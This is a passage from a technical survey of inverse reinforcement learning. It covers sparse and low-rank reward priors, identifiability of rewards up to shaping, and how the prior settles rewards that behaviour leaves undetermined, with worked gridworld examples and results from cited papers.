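where ν_t(s) is the soft value of state s at step t and ν_H = 0. The observer can choose all the other values freely. Shehab and colleagues choose them so that the reward changes as few times as possible, which means that as many of the differences r_{t+1} − r_t as possible are zero for all states and actions at once.

Minimising a count of nonzero entries is usually hard, which is one reason for using the L1 norm instead. Here the time order allows an exact solution:

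1. Start from the last step and find the longest final stretch that one constant reward can explain. Bisection finds where it begins, and each check only requires solving a system of linear equations.
2. Store this reward and the values ν at the beginning of the stretch.
3. Repeat for the steps before it, with the stored values at the end, until the stretches reach the first step.

No other solution can have its last switch earlier than this one, because that would require a longer final stretch with a constant reward. The same reasoning applies to each switch before it, so no solution can have fewer switches. For k switches, the algorithm solves on the order of k log H linear systems and runs in polynomial time.

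The proof also requires that the values at the end of a stretch never affect how long the stretch can be. Shehab and colleagues' proof of this changes the reward only in the last step of the stretch, so the reward is generally no longer constant. Potential shaping fixes this. If the end values change by δ(s), adding δ(s) to the values throughout the stretch changes the reward by δ(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) δ(s′). This change is the same at every step, so a constant reward stays constant and the theorem holds.

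They tested the algorithm on a 5 × 5 gridworld with five actions, 50 steps and five randomly placed switches. At each switch, they added random amounts to the rewards, up to 0.1 for the smallest change and 0.4 for the largest. With the exact policy, the algorithm found every switch. With a policy estimated from sampled trajectories, it needed a great deal of data:

| Trajectories | Average number of switches found | Agreement with the true intervals |
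|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

(Agreement is the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random intervals.)

The tolerances explain why. For a state with N observations at some step and an action with estimated probability π̂, the algorithm allows log π to be off by

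ε/(π̂ − ε), with ε = √(log(2/(1 − δ))/(2N)) and confidence δ = 0.9999.

If the visits are spread evenly over the 25 states, 8 million trajectories give a tolerance of about 0.02 for an action of probability 0.2. With 200,000 trajectories the tolerance is 0.14, wide enough to miss many of the changes. The algorithm therefore finds fewer switches with less data, just as a wider tolerance on the feature counts leads to more zero weights. It never found more switches than there were, so its mistakes tended to make the inferred reward simpler.

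### Rewards built from few features

Shehab and colleagues also consider rewards that change at every step but combine only a few features, r_t = Uα_t, where both the features in U and the weights α_t are unknown. If there are K features, the matrix whose columns are the rewards at each step has rank at most K, because every column is a linear combination of the same K vectors. The observer can then look for the lowest-rank matrix that fits the policy, without guessing K first.

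Minimising rank is also hard, and this time Shehab and colleagues use a relaxation. Any matrix is a sum of independent patterns whose strengths are its singular values, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. They minimise the sum of the singular values, called the nuclear norm. This is an L1 penalty on the singular values, so it tends to make some of them exactly zero. An observer who knew the policy exactly and had a prior proportional to exp(−‖R‖\*/b), where ‖R‖\* is the nuclear norm of the reward matrix R, would get the same estimate.

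In the test, the true reward had two features, one for a home square and one for a water square, with weights that drifted randomly over time. The method recovered both more cleanly than dynamic IRL, an earlier method that assumes this kind of drift. However, a low rank limits the number of features but does not determine which ones they are, because any two independent mixtures of "home" and "water" describe the rewards equally well. Shehab and colleagues aligned their result with the true features before comparing the two.

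The transfer test doesn't depend on this alignment. They computed the best policy for each learned reward in two altered worlds, one with walls and one with sticky squares, and measured how well it predicted an agent with the true reward. Higher log-likelihoods are better:

| Policy | Walls | Sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Optimal for the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
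| Dynamic IRL | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum entropy IRL with a constant reward and the true features | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Policy from the original world, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The low-rank reward closes 94% of the gap between reusing the old policy and using the true reward in the world with walls, and 73% in the sticky one. Both other learned rewards do worse than copying the agent in the world with walls. The comparison somewhat favours the low-rank method, since it started from the exact policy, while dynamic IRL could handle far fewer demonstrations than Shehab and colleagues used for their own method. They also did not test a version with a squared penalty on the rewards, which would have shown how much the low rank itself contributes.

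### Correlated features

Assuming that only a few features matter is useful only if the observer can tell which ones they are. Suppose option 1 in the ten-choice example is a route over a bridge, and the reward has separate weights for being on a bridge and being over water. Both features are 1 for option 1 and 0 for option 2, so the behaviour depends only on the sum of the two weights.

If two features are identical and the agent picks option 1 eight times, the estimated weights under the Laplace prior with b = 1 sum to 0.85, the same as the weight for a single feature. Any split of that sum into nonnegative weights has the same posterior density. Under the Gaussian prior with σ = 1, each weight is 0.54. Their sum of 1.08 is higher than the 0.90 for a single feature because splitting the total across two weights lowers the squared penalty. Duplicating a feature therefore weakens the Gaussian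 prior's effect on the total weight but not the Laplace prior's.

A trivial difference between the features can break the tie. If the water feature is recorded as 1.05 instead of 1, the Laplace estimate puts all the weight on water, because a slightly smaller weight now has the same effect. The Gaussian estimate hardly changes. If the agent is later offered a ferry, the Laplace estimate predicts that it will like the ferry as much as the bridge, but only because of the units used for water. The Gaussian estimate predicts that it will like the ferry about half as much, which is a cautious guess but no better supported by the behaviour.

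This also matters when features are correlated but not identical. Castillo and colleagues cite a linear regression result by Zhao and Yu, which guarantees that the lasso can find the right s features if no two features have a correlation above c/(2s − 1), for a constant c below 1. For five relevant features, this means correlations below about 0.11. Some patterns with stronger correlations are also harmless. But in IRL the features are counts along a path, so correlations far above 0.11 must be common. For example, an agent that has to cross the hallway to reach the kitchen adds to both counts.

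### Selecting features before fitting

Some recent work on IRL selects the features first and then fits their weights without a penalty. In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) start from all the state variables, their squares and their pairwise products. They estimate each demonstrated path's probability from how densely the demonstrations cover its states. Then they rank the features by how well each alone predicts the logarithm of this probability, and fit the best ones with maximum entropy IRL. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) also fits its selected features by plain maximum likelihood.

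Baimukashev and colleagues tested the method on three standard control problems and scored the resulting policies by the true reward:

| Features | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | −220.8 | 114.7 | −132.3 |
| Picked by hand | −214.1 | 92.9 | −500 |
| Selected by the method | −216.8 | 454.9 | −134.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with the true reward | −157.0 | 500.0 | −73.5 |

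Feature selection made a large difference only on CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart. On the other two problems, it did about as well as keeping every feature and gave a shorter, more readable reward. None of the comparisons used an L1 penalty, so the results don't show whether ranking beats a Laplace prior. Ranking features one at a time gives two copies of a feature the same score and tends to keep both, whereas an L1 penalty may drop either one.

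In *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, Qu, He and colleagues (2023) choose between classes of reward functions instead. For each class, they add the error on the demonstrations to a bound on the class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its functions can fit random noise. They then pick the class with the lowest total.

### A zero estimate and the probability of zero

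A Laplace prior is a continuous density, so the probability that a reward entry is exactly zero is 0 both before and after the observer sees any data. A MAP estimate of zero for an entry therefore doesn't mean the agent is probably indifferent to it.

When the agent chooses option 1 in 6 of 10 choices and b = 1, the posterior peaks at w = 0. But w has a 69% probability of being positive and only a 16% probability of lying within 0.1 of zero, and its posterior median is 0.23. Reporting only the estimate of zero therefore omits that the agent probably prefers option 1.

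In *The Bayesian Lasso*, Park and Casella (2008) studied the full posterior for linear regression, using data on 442 diabetes patients with 10 explanatory variables. The posterior medians were close to the lasso estimates, but none was exactly zero. The medians changed smoothly with the penalty, as in ridge regression, although those for weakly related variables approached zero faster. The 95% credible intervals contained all the lasso estimates but only six of the ten least-squares estimates. In an earlier version of the paper, they say that the method doesn't select variables automatically, though the intervals can guide the choice.

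Their sampling method relies on another way of writing the Laplace prior. Give each entry its own Gaussian prior with mean 0 and an unknown variance, and let that variance follow an exponential distribution with mean 2b². Averaging over the variance gives exactly the Laplace density with scale b. (Automatic relevance determination also gives each entry its own variance, but estimates it from the data.)

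The same mixture leads to a simple algorithm for the MAP estimate. In their work on network connections, Donner and Opper replace the L1 penalty with a squared penalty whose weight depends on the previous estimate. For a reward entry, the penalty in each round is rᵢ²/(2b|rᵢ,old|), so the closer an entry is to zero, the larger its penalty weight in the next round. An entry whose MAP value is zero approaches zero but never reaches it. In the 6-of-10 example, w is still about 0.004 after 100 rounds, so anyone counting zeros has to choose a cut-off.

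Castillo and colleagues prove that the full Laplace posterior can do badly when the true parameter vector is sparse. They attribute this to the single scale b, which has to be small enough to push irrelevant entries to zero but large enough to make the prior plausible for the relevant ones. They conclude that the lasso works because the posterior peak has a sharp corner at zero, not because the Laplace prior describes belief well.

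### Priors that give zero a probability

A spike-and-slab prior avoids the conflict by separating the two jobs. Each entry is exactly zero with some probability, the spike, and otherwise comes from a continuous density, the slab. For the ten-choice example, let the spike have probability ½ and the slab be a Laplace density with b = 1:

| Choices for option 1 | Posterior probability that w = 0 |
|---|---|
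| 5 of 10 | 66% |
| 6 of 10 | 63% |
| 8 of 10 | 34% |
| 10 of 10 | 2% |

The observer can now calculate the probability that the agent doesn't care. Even an equal split raises this probability only from 50% to 66%, because ten choices can't rule out a small preference.

Castillo and colleagues analyse a prior of this kind in regression. It first draws the number of nonzero coefficients, then which ones they are, then their values from the slab. They find that if the probability of each number falls slightly faster than exponentially, and the explanatory variables are not too strongly correlated, the posterior concentrates around the true coefficients at close to the best possible rate, without including many more than necessary. It also identifies exactly the right set if all the true nonzero coefficients are large enough to detect. The slab's width can vary over a broad range, since the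 slab no longer has to produce the zeros.

This approach takes more computation because d entries have 2^d possible sets of nonzero entries, or about 69 billion for Choi and Kim's 36 weights. Castillo and colleagues report that in regression, search methods can handle hundreds or thousands of coefficients, far fewer than the lasso can. In IRL, evaluating each candidate set would also require solving a planning problem.

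The MAP estimate also needs a new definition, because the spike's probability can't be compared directly with the slab's density. One option is to find the most probable set of nonzero entries first and then estimate their values. Another is to replace the spike with a very narrow Gaussian. *From Estimation to Sampling for Bayesian Linear Regression with Spike-and-Slab Prior* (2023) does this and connects the posterior peak to an L0 penalty, which adds a fixed amount for every nonzero entry regardless of its size.

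The horseshoe prior is a smooth alternative. Each entry is a Gaussian variable multiplied by its own scale and by a scale shared by all entries, and both scales have heavy-tailed half-Cauchy distributions. Most entries are very close to zero, while a few can be large with little shrinkage. *Conditions for Posterior Contraction in the Sparse Normal Means Problem* (2015) lists the horseshoe among the smooth priors that recover sparse signals at a nearly optimal rate. *Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019) uses a version of it in models of how people choose between two options, with a shared scale of about 10⁻⁵ so that the models start out with very simple strategies. That paper applies the prior to the weights of a decision rule and does not infer a reward.

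The horseshoe prior does not work for MAP estimation because its density is infinite at zero, so a reward vector with a single zero entry has infinite prior density, however poorly it fits the behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir's Beta prior for goal-like rewards has the same problem, with infinite density at both 0 and R_max. This shape suits a world with a few goals but leaves no meaningful maximum. They use the posterior mean, which does not have this problem.

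*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) uses a Dirichlet prior, which requires the state rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1. The paper suggests that this brings the method closer to those that bound the L1 norm. But every reward function that meets these constraints has an L1 norm of 1, so the norm cannot favour a sparse one. Any preference for sparsity must come from the Dirichlet parameters, and when these are below 1, the density is again infinite at zero.

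If the reward can take only a few values, these difficulties disappear, because every candidate has an ordinary probability. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) infer reward machines, small automata that let the reward depend on what the agent has already done, such as picking up a coffee before reaching the office. Each transition has zero reward with prior probability ¾, and the other G − 1 possible values share the remaining ¼ equally. Each nonzero reward therefore lowers the log-prior by log(3(G − 1)), which is an L0 penalty. They then look for the most probable machine using simulated annealing, a random search that gradually becomes more selective.

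The demonstrators in Topper and colleagues' three gridworlds made mistakes, and the agents trained on the inferred rewards did at least as well as the demonstrators. The average reward stayed at 1.0 in one world and rose from 0.55 to 0.68 and from 1.37 to 2.0 in the others. Topper and colleagues found that the likelihood outweighed the prior, so they divided the log-likelihood by a temperature that never fell below 50, 200 or 300, depending on the world, and left the prior unscaled. The prior is therefore much stronger than it looks. They had started with a uniform prior and say that favouring zeros was useful, but they give no scores for the uniform version.

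## What the prior decides when behaviour cannot identify the reward

Some changes to the reward have no effect on behaviour. They leave the likelihood unchanged however much behaviour we observe, so the choice between rewards that differ only by such a change depends only on the prior. For a softmax agent in a known world, we can describe these changes exactly.

### Every reward that fits

Suppose the observer knows the policy π exactly, along with T, γ and the consistency β, and the agent follows the soft version of the softmax model. If V(s) is the soft value of state s, then

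log π(a | s) = β[Q(s, a) − V(s)], with Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) ν(s′),

with ν = V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the formula works in the other direction too: every function ν gives a reward that produces π. A short way to see this is to set Q(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + ν(s). The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the soft maximum (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ) is exactly ν(s). This Q therefore solves the soft Bellman equation for r. The equation has only one solution, and its softmax policy is π.

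These rewards are the identified set. The terms with ν are potential shaping with Φ = −ν, averaged over next states. Two rewards therefore produce the same softmax policy in a known world exactly when they differ by shaping. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, traces this result to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 paper on dynamic discrete choice, the counterpart of IRL in economics.

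Cao and colleagues also explain the size of the set by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk entries, but a policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, so n numbers remain free, one for each state. On Choi and Kim's 24 × 24 board with four directions of movement, the reward has 2,304 entries and 576 numbers remain free. Building the softmax model on Q\* changes the first term of the formula but not the shaping directions.

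Setting ν to zero gives the reward (1/β) log π, one of the solutions Jeon and colleagues found. Under this reward, the soft value of every state is 0 whatever T is, so an agent would follow the same policy in any world. Using the reward to predict behaviour in a new world therefore just copies the old policy.

### The limit with unlimited data

Every reward in an identified set has the same likelihood, so the MAP estimate has the smallest penalty in its set, however much data there is. More observations reduce uncertainty about the policy, and so determine which identified set the estimate belongs to. If the agent keeps visiting every state, the estimate approaches the member of the true identified set with the smallest L1 or L2 norm.

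When all entries have the same scale, the width of the prior does not affect this limit, because the smallest member is the same for every b or every σ. An observer who chooses a very wide prior to stay neutral therefore gets the same reward as one who chooses a narrow prior. Only the shape of the prior matters, along with the relative widths if they differ between entries.

States that the agent never reaches add a further ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theory to general state and action spaces, and finds that behaviour leaves the reward undetermined up to shaping and any change in states that never occur under the agent's policy. A Laplace or Gaussian prior centred on zero gives those states a reward of zero, which is not evidence of how the agent would value them.

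### A single choice

The two priors already disagree when an agent chooses once among three options and nothing follows. Let the true rewards be 3, 1 and 0. Behaviour reveals the differences between them, but subtracting a constant c from all three leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The priors choose c by minimising

Gaussian: (3 − c)² + (1 − c)² + c²

Laplace: |3 − c| + |1 − c| + |c|

The mean minimises the sum of squared differences, so the Gaussian prior sets the mean reward to zero and gives (1.67, −0.33, −1.33). The Laplace prior sets the median reward to zero instead, because the median minimises the sum of absolute differences, and this gives (2, 0, −1).

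The constant matters if the agent can later turn down an offer. Suppose it must choose between taking option 2 and declining for a reward of 0. With β = 1, the agent takes option 2 with probability 73%. The Laplace estimate predicts 50% and the Gaussian estimate 42%.

With two options, the Laplace prior doesn't give a unique answer. If the rewards are 3 and 1, subtracting any c between 1 and 3 from both gives an L1 norm of 2, so all the rewards on the segment from (2, 0) to (0, −2) tie. The Gaussian prior gives (1, −1). The ten-choice example avoided this problem because the reward of option 2 was fixed at 0.

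### The two-state world again

In a sequential problem, let M be the matrix that turns ν into shaping terms, so that the identified set consists of the rewards r₀ + Mν for any one fitting reward r₀. The Gaussian prior minimises ‖r₀ + Mν‖₂², which is an orthogonal projection. Its solution is unique because no nonzero ν makes Mν zero. If one did, ν(s) would equal γ times an average of values of ν in every state, which is impossible for the state where |ν| is largest. The solution satisfies

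Σ_a r(s, a) = γ Σ_{s′,a′} T(s | s′, a′) r(s′, a′) for every state s.

In words, the rewards for a state's actions add up to γ times the sum of the rewards for the actions that can lead to that state, each weighted by its probability of leading there. We have no reason to expect a real agent's reward to satisfy this condition.

With a Laplace prior, MAP inference instead minimises ‖r₀ + Mν‖₁. This is a least-absolute-deviations fit, a regression that minimises the sum of absolute rather than squared errors, and it may have several solutions.

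Take the two-state world with γ = 0.5 and an agent with the staying reward, which is 1 for staying in B and 0 otherwise. With ν(A) = x and ν(B) = y, the rewards that fit are

(x/2, x − y/2, 1 + y/2, y − x/2),

in the order A-stay, A-move, B-stay, B-move. The L1 norm is smallest at x = y = 0, so the Laplace prior recovers the staying reward exactly. The L2 norm is smallest at x = −0.4 and y = −0.6, where the reward is (−0.2, −0.1, 0.7, −0.4). The Gaussian prior thus spreads a single reward over all four entries.

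The Laplace prior gives the right answer here only if the agent has the sparse reward. Setting x = −1 and y = 0 gives (−0.5, −1, 1, 0.5), which could be the reward of an agent that dislikes being in A, finds moving from there tiring and enjoys B. This agent behaves exactly like the first, so the Laplace prior returns the staying reward for it too, which is wrong in this case. Held-out behaviour from the same world can't reveal the error, because both rewards predict it equally well.

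A change in the world can reveal it. Suppose that moving fails in A, so that the agent remains there whichever action it chooses. Both actions now have the same future, and only their immediate rewards matter:

| Reward | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move | L1 norm | L2 norm | Chooses "stay" in A after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying (smallest L1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
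| Shaped | −0.5 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.58 | 62% |
| Smallest L2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 1.4 | 0.84 | 48% |
| log π | −0.88 | −0.53 | −0.23 | −1.58 | 3.23 | 1.90 | 41% |

Before the change, with β = 1, all four rewards make the agent stay 41% of the time in A and 79% of the time in B. Afterwards, an agent with the shaped reward stays in A 62% of the time, while the Laplace estimate predicts 50%. The log π reward still predicts 41%, as it would in any world.

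Because the smallest-L2 reward is unique, it can also serve as a standard form for comparing rewards, even if one doesn't believe in a Gaussian prior. The staying and shaped rewards produce the same behaviour, but the straight-line distance between them is 1.22. This is larger than the distance of 1 between the staying and residence rewards, which produce different behaviour. Replacing each reward with the smallest-L2 member of its identified set changes these distances to 0 and 0.55.

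### Zeros that appear whatever the truth is

With one reward per state-action pair, there is always an L1 solution with at least as many zeros as there are states. A Laplace estimate with many zeros is therefore not necessarily evidence of a sparse reward, although the two-state example suggests that it is.

To prove this, take an L1 solution with as many zeros as possible, and suppose it has fewer than n. Keeping those entries at zero imposes fewer than n linear equations on the n values of ν, so some nonzero ν satisfies them all. Since Mν is never zero for a nonzero ν, moving the reward along Mν changes at least one other entry. Until one of these entries reaches zero, the L1 norm changes at a constant rate. That rate must be zero, since otherwise moving in one of the two directions would lower the norm below its minimum. The reward can therefore move, without changing the norm, in whichever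 direction brings one of the changing entries to zero. This gives another L1 solution with more zeros, a contradiction.

With two actions per state, at least half the entries of some solution are therefore zero, and on the 24 × 24 board with four directions, at least 576 entries are zero. This result doesn't depend on b or on the amount of data, because every Laplace MAP estimate has the smallest L1 norm in its own identified set. These zeros come from the freedom to reshape the reward, and the threshold 1/b may add others when data are limited.

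The zeros can also be in the wrong places. For an agent with the residence reward (0, 0, 1, 1), the only L1 solution is (−0.33, 0, 0.33, 0). It has two zeros, as the proof guarantees, but one of them is for moving out of B, which has a true reward of 1. The solution also gives staying in A a negative reward, although its true reward is 0.

Any zeros in an L1 estimate beyond the n guaranteed ones show that an unusually sparse reward fits the behaviour, but not that the true reward is sparse. If the policy is known exactly and the reward has no special structure, an L1 solution will normally have exactly n zeros. In the world with two states, the estimate for the staying reward has three zeros, one more than n. But the shaped reward, which has no zero entries, leads to the same estimate.

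### Uncertainty that data cannot reduce

For an independent Gaussian prior with equal variances, the effect on the whole posterior is just as clear. Split the reward into two perpendicular parts, r = u + w, where w = Mν lies in the shaping directions. The density depends only on ‖r‖₂² = ‖u‖₂² + ‖w‖₂², so u and w are independent under the prior. The likelihood depends only on u. Bayes' rule then gives

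P(u, w | D) ∝ [P(D | u) P(u)] P(w),

and the posterior distribution of w is its prior, whatever D contains. In each of the n perpendicular shaping directions the standard deviation remains σ forever. The variances of the individual entries add up to nkσ² at the start and can never add up to less than nσ², so a fraction 1/k of the original variance always survives.

In the two-state world with σ = 1 and the staying reward, unlimited data give the reward for staying in B a posterior mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.55. The reward for moving out of B has a posterior mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.84. This uncertainty carries over to the world where moving fails, where the central 95% of the posterior for the probability of choosing "stay" in A runs from 27% to 68%. The interval includes the true value for both the sparse and the shaped agent, but its width comes entirely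 from the choice of σ.

Under a Laplace prior, or a Gaussian prior with correlated entries, u and w are generally dependent, so learning about u changes what the observer believes about w. But the data never change the conditional distribution P(w | u), so the observer learns about w only through the dependence already assumed in the prior.

Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, finds a related limit when the agent's change of behaviour is exactly a Bayesian update. The change determines which outcomes gained or lost appeal relative to others in the same context, but the baseline for each context remains arbitrary.

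### Reward scale and consistency

So far we have assumed that the observer knows β. Without it, behaviour identifies only the product βr. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how economists derive the same softmax formula by assuming that the agent always chooses optimally but has temporary preferences that the observer can't see. The spread of these hidden preferences corresponds to 1/β.

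The prior appears to settle the scale, since it favours rewards of a certain size. Writing u = βr for the identified product, though, the penalties become

Laplace: ‖u‖₁/(βb)  and  Gaussian: ‖u‖₂²/(2β²σ²)

The predicted behaviour depends on β and the prior's scale only through their product, which is βb for the Laplace prior and βσ for the Gaussian. In the ten-choice example with 8 choices for option 1, assuming β = 2 and σ = 1 gives an estimate of 0.60, while assuming β = 1 and σ = 2 gives 1.21. The predicted probability of option 1 is 77% in both cases. If widening the prior improves the fit, this could equally mean that the assumed consistency, β, was too low.

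Estimating β along with the reward makes things worse if β has a flat prior. Raising β while holding u fixed shrinks r = u/β, so the penalty falls towards zero without changing the fit. The joint maximum lies at infinite β and zero reward, where u returns to its maximum likelihood value and the prior on the reward has no effect. To avoid this, an observer needs real information about β or another way to fix the size of the reward.

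β cancels in ratios of rewards. If a traveller's reward has one weight for minutes and another for money, dividing the first by the second gives the value of time. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, cautions that this interpretation also requires exogeneity, meaning roughly that nothing left out of the model is correlated with time or cost. A penalty can also change the ratio, because with limited data it may not shrink both weights by the same proportion.

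### Watching the agent in a second world

Observations from a different world can shrink the identified set, whereas more observations of the same agent in the same world can't. A change to the reward leaves behaviour the same in both worlds only if it is a shaping term in both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition of Cao and colleagues in these terms. Their theorem concerns two softmax agents with the same reward but different transition probabilities or discount factors. If adding a constant is the only change to the reward that leaves behaviour the same in both worlds, then either the two policies identify the reward up to a constant, or no single reward fits them both.

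The two-state world meets the condition when the second world is the one where moving fails in A. The hidden changes are

(x/2, x − y/2, y/2, y − x/2) in the first world and

(x′/2, x′/2, y′/2, y′ − x′/2) in the second.

These can be equal only if x = y, which makes the change a constant. The agent's choices with the broken action therefore distinguish the sparse reward from the shaped one. Fewer than a hundred observations in A would usually be enough, since the probabilities are 50% and 62%.

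But the two worlds have to differ substantially. If moving failed only 1% of the time in the second world, how often the agent stays in A would differ by less than 0.1 percentage points between the two rewards. The reward would still be identified in theory, but distinguishing the two from the agent's behaviour in that world would take on the order of a million observations. Cao and colleagues point out that their result's practical value depends on how well conditioned the linear equations are, meaning how little they amplify small errors in the estimated policies.

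A second discount factor can also help. Someone who cares little about the future acts mostly on immediate rewards, so comparing this behaviour with that of a more patient agent helps separate the two. The abstract of Cao and colleagues suggests that two different discount factors are always enough, but their theorem still requires the condition on hidden changes. Suppose a change is hidden under both γ and γ̃, with functions ν and ν̃. Rearranging the two shaping terms gives

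Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [γν(s′) − γ̃ν̃(s′)] = ν(s) − ν̃(s) for every s and a.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so a nonconstant hidden change exists exactly when some nonconstant function of the next state has the same expected value under every action. The two-state world has no such function, so any two discount factors work. If the agent's actions don't affect the next state, every function has this property. The agent then chooses by immediate reward alone, so its behaviour is the same for every γ.

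Cao and colleagues tested the idea on a random world with 10 states and 5 actions. They took the exact policy for γ = 0.95 and searched for a matching reward from six random starting points, with no penalty on the reward's size. The rewards they found reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward. Without a prior, the starting point and the search method presumably determined which of the fitting rewards they found. When they added the exact policy for γ = 0.25, they recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

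*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also studies two softmax experts with a common reward, and extends the analysis to three worlds and to experts who differ only in their discount factors. If the agents always act optimally, the scale of the reward cannot be identified either. According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that a reward for each state can then be identified up to scale and a constant if the observer can choose several suitable worlds.

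Behaviour can also fail to identify the reward in games, where each player's best response depends on what the others do. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) seeks a reward that approximately preserves the players' strategic behaviour, rather than the exact reward. Even this can be impossible when the observer sees only one fixed pair of policies.

### Restricting the reward

An observer with data from only one world can assume that the reward has a simpler form. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward depends only on the state, softmax behaviour identifies it up to a constant under the same condition as above, that no nonconstant function of the next state has the same expected value under every action.

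The condition can fail on a chessboard where each move takes the agent to a neighbouring square, so the colour always changes. Adding c to the reward of every black square and subtracting c/γ from every white one does not change the agent's behaviour, because the discounted loss on the next white square cancels each gain on black. If the agent can bump into the edge and stay where it is, the colours no longer always alternate and the ambiguity disappears.

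Where the condition holds, the prior determines only an additive constant. A Laplace prior sets the median of the state rewards to zero, and a Gaussian prior sets the mean to zero. Zeros in a Laplace estimate are then more informative because, if the policy is known exactly, all states with an estimate of zero have the same true reward.

Behaviour can also contradict the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. In the two-state world, such a reward makes the log-odds of staying in A the negative of the log-odds of staying in B. With the staying reward, the log-odds are −0.35 in A and 1.35 in B, so no state-only reward fits. Passing this test is weaker evidence, because an agent with the crossing reward also passes. It behaves just as it would with the residence reward, so the observer would infer the residence reward instead.

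Adversarial IRL also relies on rewards of this kind. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from those of a learning agent, and builds the classifier's score from a state reward plus a shaping term. Kang shows that even perfect training only makes the score equal to log π, which the observer could have estimated directly from the demonstrations. The reward can be separated from the shaping term only if the reward depends only on the state, outcomes are certain, the transitions link the states well enough, and training reaches its ideal end point.

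Another way to identify the reward is to use a task with a known end, provided the reward stays the same throughout. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) analyses this case for deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues extend it to random outcomes. On the last step, the agent's choice depends only on the immediate reward because no future rewards remain. An agent with the staying reward then stays in A 50% of the time, and one with the shaped reward stays 62% of the time, just as when moving fails.

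Two steps are enough in the two-state world if the agent starts in A and nothing of value follows the end. The last step gives the reward up to one unknown value for each state, v(A) and v(B). Comparing the log-odds of staying in A on the first and last steps then gives, for β = 1,

log-odds on the first step − log-odds on the last step = γ[v(A) − v(B)],

which leaves only a constant. If the reward may change from step to step, as in the work of Shehab and colleagues, this comparison no longer helps.

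### Fixing one action's reward

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by declaring the reward of one action in each state. In a well-known study of bus maintenance by John Rust, the action is replacing the engine, and its cost is part of the model. Kang shows why this is enough. If the chosen action a_s has a reward of 0 in state s and β = 1, the soft values satisfy

V(s) = −log π(a_s | s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a_s) V(s′).

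V is the only unknown in this equation, which has exactly one solution. Setting ν = V in the formula for the identified set then gives every other reward.

Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, since every policy is compatible with it. That is right for the observed world, but the choice affects predictions when the dynamics change. Setting the reward for moving to 0 in both states recovers the staying reward (0, 0, 1, 0), while setting the reward for staying to 0 gives (0, 1, 0, −2). If the world changes so that moving fails in A, the agent would choose "stay" 50% of the time under the first reward and 27% under the second.

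Fixing one reward entry per state amounts to placing a zero-width prior on each of those entries. A Laplace prior has a similar effect without requiring the entries to be chosen in advance, since at least one of its solutions has at least n entries equal to zero. Unlike these zeros, the values an economist fixes can come from outside data, such as the price of an engine.

The assumptions also differ in whether behaviour could ever show them to be wrong:

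| Assumption | Behaviour that would contradict it | Left open when its conditions hold |
|---|---|---|
| The same reward in two different worlds | Two policies that no single reward fits | A constant |
| Reward depends only on the state | A policy that no state reward fits | A constant |
| Reward stays the same during a finite task | A sequence of policies that no fixed reward fits | A constant |
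| Known reward for one action per state | None | Nothing |
| Gaussian prior | None | Nothing |
| Laplace prior | None | Sometimes a set of tied rewards |

For each of the last three assumptions, every identified set contains a reward that satisfies it, so an observer can defend these assumptions only with knowledge from outside the demonstrations.

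## The most probable reward against the posterior mean and the full posterior

Ramachandran and Amir recommend summarising the posterior as a single reward by taking its mean, the average of all rewards weighted by their probability. Choi and Kim recommend taking its peak, the MAP estimate. They disagree partly because they judge the result by different standards.

### The case for the mean

Ramachandran and Amir start from the loss assigned to a wrong estimate. The posterior mean minimizes the expected loss if the loss is the squared distance from the true reward, and the posterior median of each entry minimizes it if the loss is the sum of the absolute errors. The MAP estimate is best only if every wrong estimate has the same loss, however close it is to the true reward. They add that posteriors in IRL typically have several peaks, and that the highest one then represents the rest poorly.

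In the room with two exits, when the observer can't see which one the agent takes, a search for the MAP estimate ends at rewards of either (0.90, 0) or (0, 0.90), although the observations support both exits equally. The posterior mean gives both exits the same reward, which is more consistent with that evidence, but it doesn't show that a reward at one exit alone would be enough to explain the behaviour.

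Their second argument concerns what to do with the reward. Suppose an apprentice has to choose a policy π and loses V\*(s) − V^π(s) in each state s, measured by the demonstrator's true reward. With one reward per state, the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward:

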